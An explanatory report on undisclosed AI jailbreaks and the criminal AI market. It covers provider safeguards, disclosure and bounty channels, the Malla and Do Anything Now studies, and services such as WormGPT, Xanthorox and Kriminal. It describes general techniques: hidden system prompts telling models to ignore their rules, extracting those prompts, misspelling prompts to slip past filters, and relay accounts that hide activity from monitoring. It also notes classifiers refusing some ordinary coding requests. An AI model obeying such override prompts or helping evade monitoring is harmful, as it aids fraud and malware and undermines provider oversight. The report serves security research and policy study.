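# Undisclosed AI jailbreaks in criminal forums and private markets

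## What is an undisclosed jailbreak, and why does it matter?

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The safeguards come from the provider, the company that runs the model and can see and change how it answers (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini). Providers need them because a model that can repair a program or explain a chemical reaction can also help someone write ransomware or make a weapon. Many people who find a jailbreak post it online, and some report it to the provider. Others keep it secret to use or sell. An undisclosed jailbreak is a working jailbreak that neither the provider nor the public knows about.

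A provider cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about, so an undisclosed jailbreak keeps working for whoever has it. It is also missing from the public record of a model's flaws, which includes papers, posts, incident databases and company reports. Governments and customers use that record to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. In June 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported, Anthropic blocked its new model Claude Fable 5 for all customers after the US government, which believed it knew of a way to jailbreak the model, ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that broadly defeated them. How much that result proves depends on who the testers were and whether they would have reported a jailbreak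 if they had found one.

### How a provider protects a model

Human raters, or AI systems standing in for them, score a model's answers during training, which makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes this training as the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The model learns to refuse from examples, and a jailbreak works by putting a harmful request in a form that those examples covered badly. For instance, an attacker might set the request inside a story, disguise its wording or split it into pieces that each look innocent.

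Because of those gaps, providers of the leading models now also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, the system blocks it, notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless, a range it calls the safety margin. An attacker therefore has to make a dangerous request look clearly safe, whereas making it look ambiguous used to be enough. The extra caution also means that honest users have some ordinary coding requests refused. Getting past the classifiers is a separate task from getting past the model's training, and an attacker must do both to get an answer.

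Account monitoring mostly works after misuse has happened. The provider stores conversations, searches them for patterns of misuse and suspends the customers responsible. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5, partly so that it could study jailbreaks. A typical jailbreak doesn't prevent this monitoring. The text of the attack stays on the provider's servers, where an analyst may find it a week later, so every use of a secret method risks exposing it. Evading a suspension requires other techniques, which OpenAI (2026) treats as a different kind of flaw. Its public Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of ways to evade account bans but excludes jailbreaks.

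Jailbreaks also differ in scope. Anthropic distinguishes minor ones, which unlock requests inside the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests to a model. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe because harmful projects usually take many exchanges with a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. Even so, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested.

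### What is not a jailbreak

People often call things "jailbroken AI" when no jailbreak is involved, and the differences matter because only some of these cases give a provider something to fix.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Removing or greatly weakening its trained refusals produces an uncensored model. No company filters requests to such a model or closes its users' accounts, so the person running it has no need to keep a jailbreak method secret from a company. Even with their training intact, open-weight models are easier to compromise than closed systems, by a factor of about 15 according to Davies.

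Stolen access, also known as LLMjacking, is the use of a commercial model through another customer's account or key. The thief avoids the bill and, for a while, the consequences of account monitoring, because the misuse appears under the victim's name. The model's training and the filters are unchanged, so a thief who wants help with ransomware may still need a jailbreak.

Buyers on the criminal market may not be able to see how a product works. A criminal chatbot such as WormGPT, for example, may be a wrapper, which is a chatbot that passes users' requests to someone else's model, often with hidden instructions added. In jailbreak-as-a-service, the seller supplies and maintains a jailbreak for a commercial model and charges for access to the model through it, so customers can get answers without learning the jailbreak method.

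Some misuse requires no jailbreak, because a criminal can ask an ordinary-looking question and use the ordinary answer to do harm. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards sorts requests into four groups, ranging from prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, to benign ones, such as debugging. Scanning publicly accessible systems and gathering open information about people fall into a "low-risk dual use" group, where the company blocks many requests but expects to allow many others. The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware, although other classifiers cover some of the activities that these leave out.

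### What can happen to a discovery

Who learns of a new jailbreak depends on what its finder does next.

| What happens | Who knows the method | What enters the public record |
|---|---|---|
| The finder publishes it | Everyone, including the provider and criminals | The method itself |
| The finder reports it and later publishes with the provider's agreement | The finder and the provider, then everyone | A description, after a delay |
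| The finder reports it under a confidentiality agreement | The finder and the provider | Nothing, unless the provider announces it |
| The finder keeps it for use | The finder, and the provider if monitoring catches the misuse | Nothing |
| The finder sells it | The finder and perhaps the buyers | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Nobody recognises it as a flaw | Nobody knows it as a jailbreak | Nothing, or a conversation that looks harmless |

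The disclosure rate is the share of discovered flaws that enter the public record. Publication raises it most directly. Security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) records one quick case, though Anthropic maintained at the end of June that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far was minor. Publishing usually shortens a jailbreak's life. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who work in AI safety research and have found universal jailbreaks themselves, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They warn against posting a powerful one openly, because criminals can use it until it is fixed.

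A privately reported jailbreak is known to the provider but not to the public, although the public sometimes learns some of the details. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. Outsiders know that the jailbreak existed and roughly what it could do, but not how to repeat it, and that is enough to inform a judgement about the model.

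Many reports to developers leave no public trace. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge, in a private programme whose participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of the biological and chemical weapons bounties. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions and findings, and Anthropic's bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a threat actor cannot easily obtain a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity therefore gives such a method zero for discoverability, while a method that is already public gets the full score. But a confidential report, like a sale, adds nothing to the public record. Unless OpenAI chooses to announce it, the public cannot tell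 whether nobody has earned the $50,000 for a biological jailbreak of GPT-5.6 or several people have. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It requires no non-disclosure agreement, and finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company.

Sending a report does not guarantee that anyone reads it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

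Someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it for their own use tells at most a few accomplices. The provider may still notice the misuse and work out the method from it. The jailbreak is then no longer undisclosed, even though the public doesn't know about it. Use by dangerous people is weak evidence that a method is secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, but the training could rely entirely on publicly available techniques.

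Selling a jailbreak spreads knowledge of it further, unless the seller offers access and hides the method. People have long traded zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them, in a similar way. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may have reason to sell a jailbreak on a black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

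Users sometimes get an answer the provider meant to block without knowing it was off limits, so they don't recognize that they have found a flaw. Experts can also disagree about what counts as one. Amazon researchers found the jailbreak behind the government's order against Fable 5 when they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, told The Atlantic that the model had refused to review insecure code for security problems but complied with a plainer request to repair it (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). She called this the model "working as intended" for defenders. Anthropic's own tests showed that much weaker models could write the same exploit demonstration, but the company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique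 more than 99% of the time. An ordinary programmer who stumbled on the same rewording might never have reported it as a jailbreak.

### The argument from public probing

When nobody has published a serious jailbreak of a model, that is stronger evidence that few exist than it may seem, because many people have the means and motive to find one. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them never try to jailbreak it, but if one in a thousand does, that makes at least 100,000 attackers with different skills and ideas. Paid specialists also search for jailbreaks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open competition with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks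 before releasing GPT-5.6. Finding a jailbreak brings money or reputation, and anyone who keeps one secret risks having someone else find and disclose it.

Testers also have a record of breaking weak safeguards, often quickly, so a model that withstands similar attacks has passed a test that others failed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports a trial of four leading models under identical conditions. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence of strong safeguards than a lack of reported jailbreaks from a crowd of testers, because the same team succeeded against the other two models. The evidence is still limited, since less than a week later Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

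Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious flaw exists and 100,000 people look for it independently, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. On average, ten people will find it. If everyone who finds it discloses it, the chance of hearing nothing is about e<sup>−10</sup>, or 1 in 22,000, so silence is very good evidence that the flaw does not exist. In general, if N people search, each has a chance p of finding the flaw, and each finder has a chance d of disclosing it, then the chance of silence despite a real flaw is roughly e<sup>−Npd</sup>.

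Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but added in the same statement that someone would probably find one eventually. Its stated aim was to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch attacks quickly.

The basic objection is that the people with the strongest motive to find a serious jailbreak may be the least likely to report it, which would lower the disclosure rate, d. Someone who can reliably get working malware out of a leading model loses the method as soon as the provider hears of it, and may attract the police, whereas someone who gets a chatbot to swear loses nothing by posting the trick. If only one finder in a hundred discloses, there is about a 90% chance that none of the same ten successes becomes public, so the lack of public reports is almost no evidence about whether the flaw exists. The disclosure rate could also be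 high for trivial jailbreaks and low for serious ones, in which case a public record full of small flaws would give false reassurance about large ones. Confidentiality agreements also reduce public disclosure, but the provider at least knows about the flaw.

Defenders of the argument can answer that undisclosed jailbreaks do not stay secret, because an honest tester may find and report the same jailbreak a criminal is hiding. Independently finding a flaw that someone else already holds in secret is called rediscovery. If it is common, a few people who report what they find are enough to expose what others are hiding. But if the most serious jailbreaks take rare skill or months of work to find, it may be a long time before anyone else finds them.

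## What is sold as criminal AI, and what is inside it?

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums and Telegram channels have advertised chatbots that never refuse a request. Many of these sellers don't have a jailbreak, so the number of criminal AI services doesn't reliably indicate how many jailbreaks criminals hold. Investigators who bought or probed the products found open-weight models, commercial models with a jailbreak attached and, in some cases, nothing. Other sellers sell stolen accounts.

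### What happens to a buyer's request

Suppose a buyer asks a criminal chatbot for a phishing email, a fake message from a bank or employer meant to get the reader's password. If the seller runs an uncensored model, the request goes to a server the seller owns or rents, and the model answers it without a jailbreak.

Luciferus, which appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026, seems to be a product of this type. Its seller presented it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Markovic (2026) explains in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that such tools last longer than jailbroken commercial models, which regain their restrictions once the provider fixes the flaw. Their drawback is lower quality. Ciancaglini and Sancho, who reviewed the market for the security company Trend Micro at the end of 2025, judged in *An Update on the State of Criminal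 AI* that no freely downloadable uncensored model was as powerful as the altered Gemini model they believed a rival product was using.

A wrapper forwards the buyer's request to a commercial model. The seller's server adds hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, that tell the model to ignore its rules, then sends the combined text to the provider under the seller's account and passes the answer back. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype*, from 2024, describes jailbreak-as-a-service this way and adds that criminals are wary of using ChatGPT directly in case someone traces them. The provider receives every request but sees the seller's account, not the buyer's. The seller of a wrapper does have a jailbreak, although it may be a copy of a public one. The provider can cut off all the seller's customers at once by fixing the flaw or closing the seller's accounts.

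A buyer of stolen access gets a login or an API key, a code that lets a program use a model and bills the key's owner. The phishing request goes straight to the provider without a jailbreak, so the model may well refuse it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers taking keys from poorly secured open-source AI tools and supplying them to a black market. In May 2026 the group described a more elaborate version, in which relay programs pool many accounts behind one connection and can hide an individual user's pattern of requests from safety monitoring. Some attackers also register premium accounts automatically, so a ban on one account does little to disrupt them. A wrapper's operator also needs accounts or keys and can use stolen ones.

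The last possibility is that there is no chatbot and the seller just takes the payment. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, also describes a milder deception, in which sellers repackage public models at inflated prices. Rapid7 calls many of the smaller Telegram brands "scam-of-the-month" services, but warns against dismissing them all, since some do deliver unrestricted answers.

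### The Malla study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference, was the first systematic measurement of this market. "Malla" means a malicious application built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The study's data are from 2023, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were OpenAI's main models, so it is a better guide to how sellers operate than to what a criminal can get from a model today.

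The researchers, from Indiana University Bloomington, collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised AI services for crime. These listings came from 11 vendors and covered 14 services. The earliest dated from April 2023, and most appeared that July and August.

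The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their money and never gave them access. The seller of a service called DarkBERT became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them.

#### Which sellers had a jailbreak

When a seller supplied source code, the researchers could read the model's name in it. For web services, they examined the traffic between the browser and the server. They recovered the jailbreak prompts that three of the nine services (CodeGPT, MakerGPT and XXXGPT) relied on. EscapeGPT probably used one as well, since its traffic contained the name of GPT-3.5 and a setting labelled as a jailbreak. BadGPT also ran on GPT-3.5, but the study reports no jailbreak prompt for it.

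The other four services ran on models that answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. FreedomGPT used an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT were wrappers around Davinci-002 or Davinci-003, older OpenAI models. Their customers were paying for answers they could have got through an ordinary OpenAI account. All three wrappers stopped working after OpenAI retired the models in January 2024.

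The models behind DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT were harder to identify because the sellers' own servers obscured them. The researchers gave the same malicious requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 responses and trained a classifier to tell the models apart by their answers. In testing, its precision (how often its label was right) and recall (how many of a model's answers it found) were both 87%. It could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have mislabelled a service that ran on any other model. In these three cases, its results agreed with the sellers' statements and the clues in the traffic, which makes the identifications fairly secure.

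The study also reports 182 jailbreak prompts, but only three came from services on sale. The researchers took the other 179 from free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people build and share chatbots. They found 198 chatbots there that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They counted a chatbot if it gave usable output at least once in three attempts at a request. Of the 198 chatbots, 174 ran on GPT-3.5 and only six on GPT-4.

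Many of the free chatbots displayed their prompts openly, which yielded 127 jailbreaks. The researchers recovered another 52 by getting chatbots to repeat their hidden instructions. The same method worked 93% of the time on chatbots whose instructions were already visible. It would also work against a paid wrapper, so a seller who hides a jailbreak behind a chat window may not be able to keep it from a determined customer.

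#### How well the products worked

To measure quality, the researchers took 31 malicious requests from the sellers' own advertisements and submitted each one to every service three times. They checked whether code would compile, whether emails were readable and whether the results got past common malware or spam scanners. EscapeGPT produced code that compiled in 67% of its responses, compared with 5% for XXXGPT, and no scanner flagged any of EscapeGPT's compilable code. WolfGPT wrote the best phishing emails, and two-thirds of them passed the spam filter. Price did not reliably indicate quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and produced compilable code 22% of the time, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did so 57% of the time.

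The services performed much worse in the study's practical tests. The researchers asked them for programs to exploit two known vulnerabilities in a call-centre system and ran the 22 that compiled against a copy of it. None succeeded, and many just printed a description of the vulnerability or fetched a web page about it. In another test, 83 people recruited online recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. The gap was wider for phishing websites, at 73% against 58%. These results suggest that reusing an old phishing email would have worked better for a criminal in 2023 than subscribing to one of these services.

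#### What the sellers earned

The study's only revenue estimate is for WormGPT. The researchers found two of its cryptocurrency addresses, which received 84 payments totaling $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is a modest income for the most famous product of its kind, although the seller may have had other addresses. The figure also doesn't show how many buyers received what they paid for. The researchers paid for access but never received it, and several people on underground forums reported the same experience.

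Listings also make the market look larger than it is. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still online, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked.

### WormGPT becomes a brand

WormGPT's creator announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it that June. Simonovich (2025), writing for the security company Cato Networks in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, says it ran on GPT-J, an open-source 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. The creator claimed to have trained it further on confidential malware data. Trend Micro thought it was the only criminal product of 2023 that looked like a genuine model trained on malicious material, and that the rest looked like scams or half-finished work. If that account is right, the product that made criminal AI famous contained no jailbreak of a commercial model. The Malla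 researchers could not check this because they never got access to WormGPT.

The service closed on 8 August 2023, the day the journalist Brian Krebs named the man behind it, and its operators blamed media attention. The payments that Lin and colleagues traced continued for another five weeks, so some customers apparently paid for a product that no longer existed.

FraudGPT appeared in July 2023, and what was inside it is less clear. Lin and colleagues paid for it but received nothing, and found forum users calling it a scam. David Sancho of Trend Micro, quoted in silicon.eu's *Cybercriminal Trends and Hypes*, suspected that it was a wrapper around ChatGPT or Google's Bard because it closely resembled several other services. Rapid7 says that by 2026 it had become a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial models, and that most buyers used it to organise fraud, not to write complex malware.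 None of the three confirmed a specific model. FraudGPT may have been a scam for some buyers and a working wrapper for others, especially if more than one seller used the name.

Sancho also listed WolfGPT, XXXGPT and Evil-GPT as possible fakes. Lin and colleagues had copies of all three that worked, though XXXGPT barely did. Experienced investigators can evidently misjudge a criminal product when they have seen only its advertising, which is a reason for caution about the many untested services.

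By May 2024, Trend Micro saw the market moving away from custom models. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reported that the company had found WormGPT was still the only criminal language model, while jailbreaking services such as EscapeGPT and BlackHatGPT were increasing.

#### The imitators

Later sellers reused the WormGPT name. Simonovich bought access to two versions, advertised on a forum in October 2024 and February 2025, and used jailbreak techniques on both to find out which models they ran on. The newer version's output identified the model as Grok and included a system prompt with instructions for Grok to bypass its own safeguards. When Simonovich extracted the prompt again a few days later, the seller had added instructions not to reveal it, but they did not prevent the extraction.

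The older version disclosed a system prompt that told it not to answer as the standard Mixtral model, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave two technical details that fit Mixtral's design, and Simonovich concluded with high confidence that it was running on that model. The prompt's wording is better evidence than the technical details, which Mistral has published and another model could have learned. A seller has little reason to tell a chatbot not to behave like Mixtral unless it is Mixtral. The product falls between an uncensored model and a wrapper, because the seller used instructions (and perhaps extra training) to overcome an open-weight model's refusals.

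Ciancaglini and Sancho found many more Telegram channels and chatbots using the WormGPT name in 2025 and thought it very unlikely that any were connected to the original. One group sought investment in a "next-generation" model and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors. The researchers doubted this claim, which, if false, was meant to deceive people willing to invest in crime.

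In November 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested another successor, which it calls WormGPT 4. The chatbot wrote a script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer, along with a ransom note that doubled the price after 72 hours. Its operators would neither confirm nor deny that they were jailbreaking someone else's model, and Unit 42 did not identify the model. The most expensive plan cost $220 and included the full source code. If WormGPT 4 was a wrapper with its jailbreak in that code, anyone who bought that plan also got the jailbreak.

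Unit 42 also tested KawaiiGPT, a free program on the code-sharing site GitHub that took its researchers less than five minutes to set up. It wrote phishing emails and simple scripts for stealing files or moving between computers on a network. Its creator claimed to have over 500 registered users and a custom-built model. Unit 42 left open whether the model was custom-built, but Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that KawaiiGPT is a wrapper around DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, three models from established AI companies. If they are right, anyone willing to install it could use its jailbreaks for free.

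### Xanthorox and the limits of a rented model

The developer of Xanthorox announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. In the ads, the developer claimed that it used custom-built models on dedicated servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The developer also ran a public website and a YouTube channel with tutorials, and said that Xanthorox was for ethical hacking and security research.

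Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It wrote effective, clearly explained malicious code of a kind that mainstream chatbots refuse to produce. But it had no access to the internet, stolen data or information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities. When they asked for its system prompt, it supplied one without resistance. The prompt contained instructions to disregard all guidelines and play a flirtatious female character.

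That made the researchers suspicious, because someone who controlled a model would have little need to jailbreak it, and free models without refusals were available to download. When asked what it ran on, the chatbot repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's own servers. The researchers inferred that it was an early version from the amount of text the chatbot said it could process at once. This inference about the version is weak because it relies on the chatbot describing its own specifications correctly. The researchers also allowed that the service might switch between several models.

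Google then confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been accessing its models. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, joined together with open-source software. Google disabled every account and project it had linked to Xanthorox. This is the most certain identification of a model behind any of these services, because Google could check its own records instead of trusting the chatbot or its seller. Google could also have used those records to study the jailbreak, in which case it is no longer undisclosed.

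Renting a model from Google probably explains some of Xanthorox's weaknesses. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the developer left out web browsing because visits to malicious sites might have alerted Google. Xanthorox's terms of service also banned customers from creating phishing sites, and those who did could lose their accounts. Sellers of jailbreak-as-a-service have to keep customers from attracting the model provider's attention, so they allow less than the jailbreak makes possible.

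The Xanthorox brand stayed on the market after the accounts were closed. In June 2026, Rapid7 still described it as an "emerging or ambitiously marketed platform" and reproduced its price list. The developer may have moved to other models or opened new accounts.

### Services and takedowns in 2026

Kriminal, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals on the open web, repeated the pattern in the summer of 2026. Its operators described it on a crime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the security company ThreatDown showed otherwise. Its researchers found Grok listed as the main model in the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers. When they asked the chatbot to drop its persona, it identified itself as Grok 4. It also disclosed a system prompt that told the model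 to ignore its safety policies.

Either clue could mislead by itself, since a seller can leave old names in code and a chatbot can be wrong about what it is, but they are unlikely to both point to Grok by accident. ThreatDown is less certain about Anthropic's Claude, which the code listed for handling long documents, because the chatbot's answers did not confirm this and the code did not show how Kriminal got access. Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages sent. Even if those figures are real, they come to about eight messages per user, which suggests most people tried it and left.

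The evidence on Luciferus is thinner. Its seller claimed a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos could not verify that and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, it supplied source code. The researchers did not run the code, so the test does not show how good the answers are. A similar product, DIG AI, is an uncensored tool on the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software to reach. Underhill's *DIG AI* (2026) dates its discovery to 2025.

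EvilTokens, the target of the year's largest takedown, was a different kind of product. Launched in February 2026, it helped criminals break into email accounts and decide whom to defraud. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. In September, Microsoft used a US court order to seize 50 websites and take the product offline, and London police arrested two men whom Microsoft described as alleged operators. Both were later released on bail.

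EvilTokens, the most damaging AI crime service that investigators documented in this period, used several AI models. Microsoft thanked OpenAI for its help but declined to name the other companies involved. Greig's account does not mention a jailbreak, and much of the work may not have required one. The AI summarised and translated emails, found invoices and worked out who could approve payments, which are all tasks an office worker might give a chatbot.

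Prices for all these products vary widely.

| Product | Asking price | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | €60–100 a month, €550 a year or about €5,000 for a private installation | Simonovich |
| FraudGPT, 2023 | €90 a month | Lin and colleagues |
| WormGPT 4, 2025 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Unit 42 |
| KawaiiGPT, 2025 | Free | Unit 42 |
| Xanthorox, 2025 | $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for the advanced package | Sancho and colleagues |
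| Kriminal, 2026 | Free to $99 a month | Todd |
| Luciferus, 2026 | $35–75 a month on the forum, $22–47 on its own website | Markovic |
| EvilTokens, 2026 | $1,500 to join, then $500 a month | Greig |

Xanthorox charged $300 a month for a jailbroken Gemini, while Kriminal's paid access to a jailbroken Grok started at $12.99. The most expensive subscription was EvilTokens, a complete system for committing fraud. Rapid7 warns that prices change quickly with takedowns, rebranding and scams, and an asking price does not show that anyone paid it.

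### Who is describing the threat

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. Simonovich's article ends by recommending Cato's products, and Unit 42's advertises the company's AI security assessments and emergency response team. Sancho and colleagues used a forthcoming Trend Micro scanner in their tests and recommend the company's filtering product as the answer to services like Xanthorox. An executive of Halcyon, another security firm, described the market at a security conference in June 2026, and Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that it was surging.

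This commercial interest gives the companies a reason to make criminal products sound more advanced than they are, though it doesn't make their findings false. Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT "purpose-built" malicious models, although its article doesn't establish what either one runs on. The companies' technical observations are more reliable than the descriptions around them, particularly when the observations make the threat look smaller. Trend Micro's researchers, for example, called Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming" even though they had reason to present it as formidable.

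Google's interest is different, because it was reporting misuse of its own model and would naturally want to emphasise that it had closed the accounts. Its confirmation was also an admission that a criminal service had been running on Gemini, which a company has little reason to invent.

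## Are the jailbreaks criminals use really unknown to the public?

Criminals mostly seem to use jailbreaks that anyone could find online, or simple pretexts that take no special knowledge. Some may also have private methods, but no well-documented case clearly shows one. The fullest account concerns a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which stole access to an image generator and got past its filters with the help of a program it had posted on the open web. Nearly all the evidence comes from open forums and from people whom investigators caught, so we can learn little from it about more careful criminals.

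### The test for an undisclosed jailbreak

A jailbreak is undisclosed only if it worked when someone used it and neither the provider nor the public knew about it at the time. Showing that it worked requires the model's answers, ideally alongside evidence that the model refuses the same requests without the jailbreak. Only the provider can say whether it already knew, and it may prefer to keep quiet. Checking what the public knew means searching papers, posts and forums for the same method, but a search may fail to find a method that was already public.

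An advertisement for a "private" method provides none of this. The seller may have copied the method from a public page, or may not have one. Sellers also falsely deny using jailbreaks, as Kriminal's operators did. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, published in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in December 2026, reported that darknet sellers were passing off AI models as special hacking tools. Experts told the newspaper that buyers were overpaying for ordinary models with their safeguards in place.

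Even an honest seller can be wrong about what is private. For example, a seller might take a well-known jailbreak that has the model play a character with no rules, change the character's name, and rewrite a few sentences. Nobody else has that exact text, and a filter trained on the original may miss it, but the method is public. If a proper fix for the public version would also stop the seller's version, both use the same flaw and only the wording is private.

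### What people shared in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the best early data on where jailbreaks come from, though the data are now three years old. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit communities, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers relied largely on users' own labels to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

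Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts refined and posted jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active of these, on Discord, posted 36 over about eight months and quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4.

#### How well the public jailbreaks worked

To test the prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, from malware to legal advice, then checked their relevance by hand. They grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into families, took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and asked every question five times with each prompt. That made 107,250 attempts, which they ran on six models. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or talking about the subject in general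 terms.

For GPT-3.5, they repeated the test on three versions of the model and added a sample of 129 jailbreaks from smaller families.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
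| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because GPT-3.5 freely answered questions on some milder subjects, such as political lobbying. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of questions without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and all of them with the best. These figures measure how often the model answered, and the answers may still have been of little use to a criminal. In the same year, none of the exploit programs that Lin and colleagues got from criminal services worked.

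Five of the public prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. For most of 2023, then, criminals had little reason to develop or buy secret jailbreaks, because free ones worked almost every time and stayed online for months. The age of these prompts also shows that a provider can take months to fix a public flaw. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only one, the research group LMSYS, had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper.

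The November version was much harder to jailbreak. It refused even to add one and one when the question came with one of the blocked prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. But when the researchers put typing errors in about a tenth of the words, the success rate of the best prompt rose from 48% to 86%. A seller in late 2023 could therefore have misspelled a public jailbreak and offered it as a "private" one that outperformed the public ones.

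#### How prompts moved out of semi-private groups

Most jailbreak families first appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites that collect prompts an average of 23 days later. Jailbreaks that started on Discord, where servers require an invitation, took longer to spread than those that started on Reddit, which anyone can read. One of these Discord families, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Some of this delay was deliberate, as posters on Discord asked other members not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

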